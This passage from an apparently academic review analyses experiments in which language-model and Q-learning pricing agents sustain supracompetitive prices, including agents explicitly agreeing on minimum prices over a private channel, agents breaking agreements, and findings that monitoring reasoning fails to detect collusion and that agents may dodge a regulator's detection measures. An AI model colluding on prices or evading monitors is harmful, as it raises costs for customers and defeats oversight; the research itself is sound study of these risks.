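The experiment largely removes the objection about training time, because 300 rounds take ten hours at 30 price changes an hour and twelve and a half days at one change an hour. The arguments about random exploration don't apply either, because a language-model agent has no exploration rate that fades on a schedule and no table entries that become outdated. It writes down which prices it plans to test and then tests them.

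Another objection is that both sellers use copies of one model, usually with the same instructions, so they may coordinate simply because they interpret similar data in the same way. The market is also the same stylised one as before, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out many real-world complexities and that they studied only one time horizon. The results also depend on the wording of the instructions, which a firm might choose without much thought.

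A further problem is that a recent model may have been trained on papers about this very market, including its competitive and monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, which offers some protection. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran a replication with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found no significant difference between these currency units. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on memorised prices, but it could still have been applying a memorised lesson about price wars.

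### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues use the term "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. They looked for punishment separately, in the agents' notes and in how the agents reacted to each other.

The plans from the main experiment contain 88,419 sentences, and 239 of them mention a price war. A program that compares meanings classed 221 of the 239 as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of those 221 came from agents with the profit wording. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers returned to rounds 2 to 13 of finished runs. They replaced the agent's plans with a sentence that advised against a price war, erased its insights, and had the model set the price again.

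The new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the original ones, an increase of about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The same procedure lowered prices by 0.038 when the researchers inserted sentences that recommended undercutting. The content of the notes therefore matters, because erasing the old notes would not by itself move prices in opposite directions.

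Inserting sentences about price wars into the agents' plans provides causal evidence of a kind that nobody has for Q-learning, but the effect explains only a small part of the markup. Such sentences made up 0.3 percent of the plans. Inserting them raised prices by 0.058 with the undercutting wording and by only 0.020 with the profit wording. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit wording were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention them. Alternatively, those agents' prices may have had less room to rise because they were already high.

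An agent may expect punishment from a rival that would not in fact punish. Fish and colleagues therefore also estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round:

price = constant + γ × own last price + d × rival's last price

A positive d means the agent lowers its price after its rival does, and a positive γ means the change persists. If the rival changes its price permanently, the agent eventually matches a share d/(1 − γ) of the change. The table compares the estimates for rounds 101 to 300 with Garra's estimates for DeepSeek-V3.1.

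| | γ | d | Share eventually matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, profit wording | 0.484 | 0.103 | 20% |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 0.280 | 0.022 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit wording | 0.919 | 0.077 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, undercutting wording | 0.829 | 0.165 | 96% |

Fish and colleagues consider their estimates consistent with reward and punishment. The agents do lower their prices when a rival does, but by too little to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 per round, and one permanently lowers its price to 1.58. If the other matches 20 percent of the cut, it ends up charging 1.74, and the undercutter earns about 0.339 per round. The estimates come from price movements in ordinary play, so the agents might respond more harshly to a sudden large cut. Researchers could test this by forcing one agent to make such a cut.

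The DeepSeek agents reacted strongly enough. A rival that matches 95 percent of the same cut ends up at 1.59, which leaves the undercutter with a profit of only 0.270. But when given the undercutting wording, these agents followed each other just as closely, and their average price was below the competitive level. Sellers that copy each other's price changes can stay at a high price or a low one, so the reactions may help keep prices high but don't explain how they became high.

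### Patience and information

If fear of future losses keeps prices high, agents that care less about the future should charge less. Fish and colleagues tested this by changing the undercutting wording to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 under the original wording, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that telling the model to value the future less made it write more about the future.

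Keppo and colleagues instead stated a numerical discount factor in the prompt. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Each condition had ten runs, which ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after a maximum of 1,000 rounds. The average price was 1.80 with a discount factor of 0.95, and 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price, with a discount factor of 0.

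This comparison is the best evidence against spurious collusion in these experiments. The impatient agents found the competitive price without knowing the demand function, so the patient agents, who didn't know it either, probably hadn't just overlooked a profitable price cut when they charged 1.80. The comparison is weaker evidence that the agents learned to threaten punishment for price cuts, because they read the discount factor as text, and a model that knows the textbook theory can recognise a discount factor of 0 as the case in which sellers compete.

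Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers. They compare every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table instead uses the competitive and monopoly prices that their demand function implies for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
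|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, which is unexpected from both theory and the Q-learning results. With five sellers, prices never settled close together, so the price reported is the lowest in the final round, averaged over runs. Keppo and colleagues put this price only 3 percent above the competitive level and conclude that collusion fails, but it is 15 percent above the competitive price for five sellers.

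Prices also depend on what the agent can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of Fish and colleagues' design at a time and ran each version five times. Prices stayed high when the agent had to choose from a list of 21 prices, and when it gave a probability for each price on the list instead of a single price. They fell most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the round-by-round history with a summary. Runs varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

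Bichler and colleagues also studied a market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller serves everyone. Agents designed like those of Fish and colleagues still kept prices well above cost. Agents that received summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds soon cut their prices to the lowest on the list. A firm might choose the second design just because it costs less to run, since it needs far fewer calls to the model.

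Hiding the rival's prices makes it harder to punish a price cut, but it also prevents the model from copying those prices, so the result fits both explanations. It does show that the tendency to charge high prices depends on the whole set-up, including the data feed, and not just on the model.

### Nine models compared

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, put each of nine models into markets with copies of itself. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and each model had six to ten runs per market, divided between two prompt wordings similar to those of Fish and colleagues. They mainly study the agents' written reasoning and conclude that monitoring it is not enough to detect collusion.

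Lee and Park report profit gains averaged over all rounds, but their two-seller figures need correcting. Their appendix gives a competitive profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, whereas the market they describe yields 0.223 and 0.3375. One of their average scores is 1.04, which would be impossible with the right benchmarks. The third column shows the corrected scores, assuming Lee and Park calculated the originals from the appendix figures. Their three-seller benchmarks are nearly right.

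| Model | Two sellers, as reported | Two sellers, corrected | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.69 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.29 | −0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.38 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.66 | −0.59 |
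| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.90 | −1.57 |

The first three are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the others are smaller models that anyone can download. Lee and Park find that all three commercial models collude with both two and three sellers, and that adding the third seller weakens collusion. After the correction, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly colludes less with three sellers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is close to competitive with two. The three-seller results are very noisy. With the profit-oriented wording, Sonnet's average was 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69 across three runs.

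Llama-3.1 8B charged less than its production cost in the three-seller market and lost money on every sale, so the negative scores aren't a sign of healthy competition. Lee and Park's prompt may have contributed to the below-cost pricing, because it gave the agent only the last round's prices and its cumulative profit, not its cost or the quantity sold. Fish and colleagues would probably have excluded most of these models, because they let an agent compete only after it had found the monopoly price on its own.

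Collusion is not limited to large commercial models. The agents that reached 1.80 in Keppo and colleagues' experiment ran on a version of Qwen-2.5 32B that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning, while the ordinary version has one of the lowest scores in the table. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion from a DeepSeek reasoning model with only 7 billion parameters, using prompts modelled on those of Fish and colleagues. Reasoning training may explain why these models collude, but their agents also received much more information about their market than Lee and Park's did.

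The prompt's wording affected most of the nine models. With two sellers, Claude Haiku 4.5's reported score fell from 0.72 to 0.02 when the prompt mentioned that a lower price may attract customers, and Qwen-2.5 14B's from 0.25 to −0.84. With three sellers, Haiku's score rose from 0.02 to 0.35 after the same change. With so few runs, such reversals may well be due to chance.

### Attempts to bring prices down

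A firm cannot rule out collusion by asking the model about it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether its pricing advice would lead to collusion, it answered that it would not help with that. Garra repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, then tested three measures more active than asking the model.

In that replication, the profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording, but both wordings produced lower prices than they had with GPT-4. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the profit wording and in 29 percent with the undercutting wording. One sentence in the instructions therefore largely determined whether this model priced above the competitive level.

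Garra then ran each measure seven times with each wording. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds, with the price index in brackets.

| Measure | Profit wording | Undercutting wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (0.57) | 1.40 (−0.17) |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 (0.24) | 1.45 (−0.04) |
| Penalty for overcharging | 1.51 (0.08) | 1.43 (−0.09) |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 (−0.37) | 1.29 (−0.57) |

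The warning stated that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that persistently high prices may lead to penalties. It more than halved the price index for the profit wording, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-5-mini also respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions are easy to add, but the seller has to include them, and the seller profits from high prices.

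The penalty lowered prices without any change to the prompt. Garra subtracted an amount from each seller's profit that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and the agents saw only the reduced profit. By the last 50 rounds, the penalty took less than 5 percent of profits with the profit wording, and prices were close to competitive. So the agents respond to changes in profit as well as to changes in the prompt. But the penalty makes high prices less profitable for any seller, whether or not it colludes, so the drop in prices is weak evidence about why they had been high. The penalty also requires a regulator who knows the competitive price, which is hard to determine outside a simulation.

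The third seller picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in each round, whatever the others did. Its presence lowers the competitive price for the two agents to about 1.39, so some fall in prices was to be expected. But the agents' prices fell below 1.39, low enough that they were giving up profit. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, three sellers reached the monopoly price when the third was another copy of the same model. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but together they suggest that a newcomer disrupts high prices mainly when it doesn't follow the others' prices.

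## Language models that set prices: mixed models and richer markets

In most experiments with language models, every seller runs a copy of one model with the same goal and the same data. Real sellers differ in all three. Two studies of whether such differences lower prices seem to disagree. Keppo and colleagues call collusion among language models fragile, while Lee finds that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion.

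### Different goals and different data

Keppo and colleagues begin with a model in which both sellers follow grim trigger. Each seller must be patient enough on its own account, so a single impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. Poor data also matters, because a seller that can't see its rival's prices may miss a price cut. If it notices a cut with probability ρ, its rival keeps the price high only if the rival's discount factor satisfies

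δ ≥ gain/(gain + ρ × loss),

where the gain is what a cut earns in one round and the loss is what each later round of punishment costs. In the two-price market, the gain is 0.0304 and the loss is 0.1146. The threshold is 0.21 if the seller always notices a cut, 0.35 if it notices half the time and 0.73 if it notices one cut in ten. At a discount factor of 0.95, a 1.4 percent chance of detection would be enough.

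The experiment used the same DeepSeek agents as the comparison of patient and impatient pairs. The agents could not communicate, and each was prompted to maximise its own discounted profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 0.67 |
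| Language model and frozen Q-learning program | 1.51 | 0.07 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 0.24 |

Differences in patience and data clearly lowered prices, but not to the competitive level of 1.47, which the grim-trigger model predicts when one seller is impatient. The remaining markup doesn't require a threat of punishment. If the impatient seller always chooses the price that maximizes its profit in the current round, the patient seller's most profitable fixed price is about 1.65, and the impatient seller responds with 1.55. The patient seller then earns 0.237 and the impatient one 0.299, both more than the 0.223 they would earn under competition. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

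Something similar happened when one agent lacked data. In the run described, that agent kept its price at 1.60 even when its better-informed rival tried higher prices, and the rival settled at 1.55. A seller that never reacts cannot punish a rival for undercutting, so this markup is at most spurious collusion.

The low prices against Q-learning programs are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of program can't read each other's signals. But frozen Q-learning programs also lose nearly all their coordination when they are paired with Q-learning programs they didn't train with. The Q-learning programs in this test had also explored very little, since at the stated speed each makes only about 250 random picks in total. Because prices never settled, each of the two prices in the table is the lower of the two sellers' prices in the last round, which understates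 the average.

The word "fragile" is a less good fit for the results of a smaller check using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which had five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.925. The average fell to 2.00 with one impatient agent and 2.09 with one poorly informed agent. If both sellers charged these averages, the profit gain would be 0.14 for the patient pair, 0.96 with an impatient agent and 0.83 with a poorly informed one. The differences between sellers lowered prices but brought profits closer to those of a successful cartel.

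The GPT-5-mini results also complicate the comparison between patient and impatient agents. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, at which each earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. That is not the best price for a single round, so telling them to ignore the future evidently did more than remove the threat of punishment.

### Four models from four companies

Lee varied the model but kept the goal and the data the same. Four sellers competed in a larger version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.331 and the monopoly price is 2.054. The models were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales, profits and notes. The agents could not communicate, and the prompt did not mention cooperation or undercutting.

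Each of the eleven combinations had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the results below cover the last 50 rounds of each run. The fifth column gives the profit gain expected from averaging the single-model markets, and the last column counts the runs in which prices had practically stopped changing.

| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit gain | Expected gain | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
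| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
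| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Lee describes the profit gains as shares of the "monopoly rent", the extra profit a monopoly earns over competition. As shares of the whole monopoly profit, the single-model figures are 88 percent for Claude, 84 percent for Gemini, 55 percent for DeepSeek and 32 percent for GPT. Competing sellers would earn 41 percent. The GPT sellers earned less than that mostly because they charged too much, although prices fell below cost in two runs.

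Profit gains were higher than expected in the two-model markets that included Gemini, and lower than expected in the other two-model markets and the market with one of each model. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, prices then fell for about 30 rounds, and both models mostly stopped adjusting. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tends to settle at a higher price, whereas a single Gemini seller lowers its price when it faces three rivals that start lower. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for each combination is weak. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, only the shortfall in the market with one of each model remained significant, and only on one of two tests. The effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between two batches of ten runs.

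Lee also concludes that collusion is a fixed property of the model, but the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the Claude model in this experiment, cast doubt on that. In Lee and Park's markets, it was close to competitive with two sellers and had a profit gain of only 0.19 with three. In this experiment, its profit gain reached 0.79 with four, although more sellers should make collusion harder. Lee and Park's agents received much less information about their market, so the data an agent receives may matter as much as the model.

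### Who gains, and is anyone punished?

In the two-model markets, the DeepSeek sellers earned more than their partners, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. The seller that keeps its price up therefore earns less than the one that prices just below it. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79. Under this demand function, a seller that charges 0.06 less than its rival sells 27 percent more, and at these prices earns about 18 percent more. Lee reports the same ranking in the market with one of each model, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

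After round 30, Gemini agents answered a new undercut with a price cut in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. A seller that punished undercutting would respond more often. Many of the undercuts were small, so the agents might respond more harshly to a large one, but Lee did not force any price cuts to test this.

Four of the Gemini runs can't be collusion. In these runs, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned 0.034 each, less than half the competitive profit. Any one of them could have earned about 0.54 in a single round, sixteen times as much, by cutting its price to 1.80. The agents overlooked this gain, and their written reasoning used the vocabulary of collusion, describing the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

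*Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran five two-seller markets for 30 rounds and then replaced the agent at one or both firms. Prices rose because the new agents opened near the highest price they were told they could charge. Among frozen Q-learning programs, replacement instead restores competition. But *Sticky Collusion* followed the new agents for only ten rounds, and in Lee's markets prices took up to 30 rounds to come down.

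### Do the two studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Keppo and colleagues report prices, whereas Lee bases the conclusion about mixing on profits. The average profit gain did not differ significantly between single-model markets (0.40) and mixed ones (0.31). But the average price was lower in the mixed markets (1.72 versus 2.08), as was the price index (0.54 versus 1.04). Each model is equally common in both groups, so the lower prices aren't caused by leaving out the model that charges the most.

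Most of the fall comes from GPT, whose sellers charged far too much when they competed only with each other. Without the markets that include GPT, the average falls from 1.90 to 1.82. Mixing therefore helped customers in Lee's experiment too, but largely by lowering prices that were too high even for the sellers' own profits.

The two studies also vary different things. Keppo and colleagues found large price drops when sellers had different goals or data, which Lee held constant. Their nearest equivalent to Lee's mixtures pairs a larger and a smaller DeepSeek model. The price hardly changed in that pairing, but it took longer to settle, 458 rounds on average instead of 195. In the run they describe, the larger model settled at 1.75 and the smaller at 1.80, so the lower-priced seller again earned more. Together, the results suggest that different goals and data lower prices more reliably than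 different models do.

### Mixed set-ups

Two firms can also buy the same model but set it up differently. Bichler and colleagues paired two such agents in a market where the products are identical, a unit costs 0.10, nobody pays more than 0.36, and the cheapest seller serves everyone. One agent saw the full price history and chose a single price. The other saw a summary of past results and gave a probability for each price on a list.

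When both agents could see each other's prices, the first stayed at 0.36. The second matched it in two-thirds of the last 100 rounds, charged one step less in the rest, and took 66 percent of the profit. When the second agent could not see the first's prices, the market price averaged 0.26 and the second agent took 71 percent of the profit. Hiding prices lowered them sharply in Bichler and colleagues' markets of identical agents. Here they fell only partway, because an agent can learn from its own sales that a high price still works.

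Prices did not consistently fall as the number of sellers rose. Three-seller markets that combined the two set-ups ended with prices close to cost, at 0.112 to 0.118. A market of three full-history agents ended at 0.26, and a market of four ended at the ceiling of 0.36. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, so these outcomes are possible but may not be typical.

Bichler and colleagues have firmer evidence on why a firm might adopt a language model. An agent that received summaries and revised its prices every 25 rounds played ten runs against each of four standard learning methods, including Exp3. It took 71 to 72 percent of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. The full-history agent did worse against a fast learner that calculates what every price would have earned. That learner priced one or two steps below it and took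 71 percent of the profit, until the language model stopped pricing high after about 200 rounds. A high-pricing agent can therefore be a poor choice for a firm that doesn't know its rivals.

### Firms that choose quantities

Other experiments add unequal firms and several products. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 choose how much to produce and invest. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together had 95 percent of the market, produced less than they would under competition. The smallest firm produced more than it would under competition, and all five gained from the higher price. As in Lee's markets, a seller can benefit when its rivals hold back, even if it doesn't hold back itself.

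The study infers deliberate tacit collusion, partly because the agents chose the most profitable investment 99.8 percent of the time and so were evidently able to optimise. This is weak support because the best investment was always 20 percent, whereas the best output depends on what four rivals produce.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, study two firms that each sell the same two products. They build on an experiment by Lin and colleagues. One firm can make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total output of that product. Competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, at a price of 63. If each made only its cheaper product, it would produce 60 units at a price of 70, and its profit per round would rise from 1,444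 to 1,800.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score this division of the market from 0 to 4, according to how far firms specialise and dominate a product. Pairs running the same model averaged 2.98 and pairs running different models 3.22, so mixing models did not prevent it. But the score doesn't measure prices. In Lin and colleagues' study, firms often settled at outputs of about 80 and 5. If those figures are units, total output is 85 and the price is 57.50, which is below the competitive level. Some of this specialisation may reflect each firm's cost advantage.

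Enforcement adds the most realism. Under published rules, a monitoring program issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The average score fell from 3.10 to 1.82 across 90 runs, and the share of runs in the most severe category fell from 50 to 6 percent. The program detected violations partly by using the same measures of specialisation, so the firms may have learned to avoid the signs of market division rather than to compete.

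A written ban without penalties hardly changed the average, which was 3.02, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In Keppo and colleagues' market, by contrast, telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04. An agent that sets prices can comply simply by charging less, but how a firm should comply is less clear when specialising in its cheaper product is also good business.

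### Agents that can talk to each other

The agents in the price and quantity experiments above could not message each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game played both with and without messaging. Three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. The account mentions no instruction to cooperate.

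When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. This shows that the agents will fix prices without being asked to, but an explicit agreement is ordinary cartel behavior, not evidence of tacit collusion.

The version without direct communication is more relevant to whether agents collude spontaneously. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But the account gives no price level, competitive benchmark or number of runs, and sellers with equal costs may also charge the same price when they compete. The prices could also match because agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, a tendency Anthropic stresses. In another of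 its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of shared code the same name.

Different models can also agree on prices, but they don't necessarily keep to the agreements. In a simulated vending-machine business run by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times, Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one.

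## Evidence from human subjects and real markets

People also keep prices high without an agreement, both in laboratory experiments and in real markets. If pricing programs replace managers who would have colluded anyway, customers may lose little. The simulations described so far can't show how much the programs raise prices above what people would charge, because the simulated markets differ from those used in experiments with human subjects.

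### Programs and people in the same market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested algorithms and humans in the same market. Two or three sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Each of 60 simulated customers buys one unit from the cheapest seller if its price is 4 or less. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner uses 1 as the competitive price. With two sellers, a price of 2 is also stable in a single round, since each seller earns 60 at that price and would still earn 60 by undercutting to 1.

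The programs used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-round memory of prices. The 313 human participants came from a University of Düsseldorf subject pool and took part online in 2021. Those who set prices played three games, each against different people. Every round had a 5 percent chance of being the last, which weights future profits the same way as the programs' discount factor. The games lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds. The table shows average market prices.

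| | People, first game | People, second game | People, third game | Programs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

Pairs of programs charged significantly more than pairs of people in every game. With three sellers, this price gap had disappeared by the third game. Both patterns held when Werner doubled the number of games to six. Werner reports that the programs' strategies made undercutting unprofitable in 81 percent of two-seller runs and 63 percent of three-seller runs.

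The programs had far more practice than the people. People played 53 rounds, whereas each two-seller program made about 100 million random picks to fill a table of only 216 entries. Werner chose these settings because they had produced the best program in a search over 10 million simulated markets. Werner reports similar conclusions with other settings, but the three-seller result looks sensitive to the choice. Across all the settings in the search, 53 percent of three-seller programs learned to charge the competitive price whatever happened, compared with 1 percent at the chosen settings.

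### People against a program

Werner then had people compete against the best program, with its policy frozen. Werner selected for programs that earned high profits in all situations and had learned good replies to their training partners. The selected program played a version of win-stay-lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise it charged 1. Participants knew which sellers were programs but not how the programs worked. The prices below are averages over all three games.

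| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference. The program did better than the rematching experiments would suggest, possibly because it was carefully selected. The 100 best two-seller programs had all learned the same strategy, so programs that two firms trained and selected separately could collude from the first round. But this market has only 36 situations, compared with 225 in the 2020 study, which leaves less room for programs to develop incompatible strategies.

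Participants varied widely around these averages. In the third game against a single program, Werner estimates that 61 percent of people kept cooperating at a price of 4 and 10 percent always charged 1. The other 29 percent tried to exploit the program by charging 1 until the program returned to 4, then undercutting it at 3. This strategy earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, less than the 120 from cooperating. Against two programs it earns an average of 100, more than the 80 from cooperating, yet again 29 percent of people used it.

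A single program did worst in a market with two people. It charged 4 only if all three sellers had charged the same price, either 4 or 1, so both people had to cooperate with it at the same time. Most groups never did, and the average price was lower than with three people, although the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.07). The first firm to adopt such a program in a three-seller market could therefore lose money.

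### A simpler game with the opposite result

In *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2026), Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, including Werner, compared programs with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that people usually cooperate more. Each player earns 25 if both defect and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperate, depending on the version of the game. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other earns 12. The three rewards for mutual cooperation, combined with four discount factors, make 12 versions.

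Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs in each of 12 versions. They recruited 240 people for four of the versions and used data from earlier experiments for the other eight. The table shows how often players cooperated in six of the versions. The last two columns differ in how many times random exploration alone takes a program to each entry in its Q-table, about 20 or about 1,000.

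| Discount factor | Reward | People | Programs, 20 visits | Programs, 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

At 20 visits, the setting closest to the 2020 study, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. The comparison if anything favours the programs, because their figures cover only play after training, while the figures for people include the rounds in which they were still learning. Extensive exploration made the programs cooperate more than people when patience and the reward were both high, but it made them cooperate less in most other versions.

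This helps reconcile the two studies. Werner's two-seller programs had a discount factor of 0.95 and explored even more extensively, and programs do best under these conditions. The number of available actions may matter too, because a prisoner's dilemma has only one way to cooperate, whereas Werner's participants had to settle on one of several prices without talking to each other. Neither study supports a general claim that reinforcement learners collude more than people.

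Programs and people also cooperated in different ways. When both the discount factor and the reward were high, people mostly used grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Programs mostly used win-stay-lose-shift or a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs using the latter strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Some of the programs' cooperation is spurious, because this strategy doesn't deter cheating. With a reward of 48, a player who always defects against it earns 50 and 25 in alternate rounds, while a player who also uses it earns 48 and 25.

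In these experiments, people changed partners after each game, while the programs kept the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues also rotated the programs within groups of ten, cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48. Grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Changing partners thus made cooperation rarer and more dependent on punishment. Training also takes longer with ten learners, which may explain part of the change.

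### German petrol stations

The most detailed field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which studies German petrol stations. These stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013, so researchers can follow each station's prices. According to trade publications, advanced pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

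Assad and colleagues therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices between 2016 and 2018. They measured the number of price changes per day, their average size and the time a station took to respond to a rival. Stations with a clear break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine on average, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its three measures had their sharpest break within four weeks of each other. This test identified 3,323 stations as adopters, more than half of which appeared to adopt in spring or summer 2017.

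Adopters differed from other stations even before 2017. For example, they were in denser areas and had more competitors. To separate the effect of the software from such differences, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of adopters among other stations of its brand. A brand's headquarters can subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station.

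By this method, adoption raised the average margin (the pump price minus the wholesale price and taxes) by 0.8 cents per litre, or 9 percent. A direct comparison without the correction shows almost no effect, so the result depends heavily on the method. Stations without a competitor in their postcode had no significant change in their average margin, which is one reason to trust the result. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, margins at those stations should have risen too.

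Nearly 1,300 postcodes had exactly two stations. Neither station adopted algorithmic pricing in 780 of them, only one did in 390, and both did in about 100. Margins did not change when only one station adopted it, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38 percent, when both did.

The size of this effect varies between versions of the study. In the first version, Assad reported 28 percent. Clark and Ershov's summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), describes a later version that dropped the size of price changes as a measure and added responses to oil prices and local weather. That version classed about 20 percent of stations as adopters and found that adoption raised margins by 15 percent overall, and by almost 40 percent in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. A webinar notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30 percent for the same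 kind of market. The journal version, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), keeps the main finding that margins in these small markets rise only if all stations adopt.

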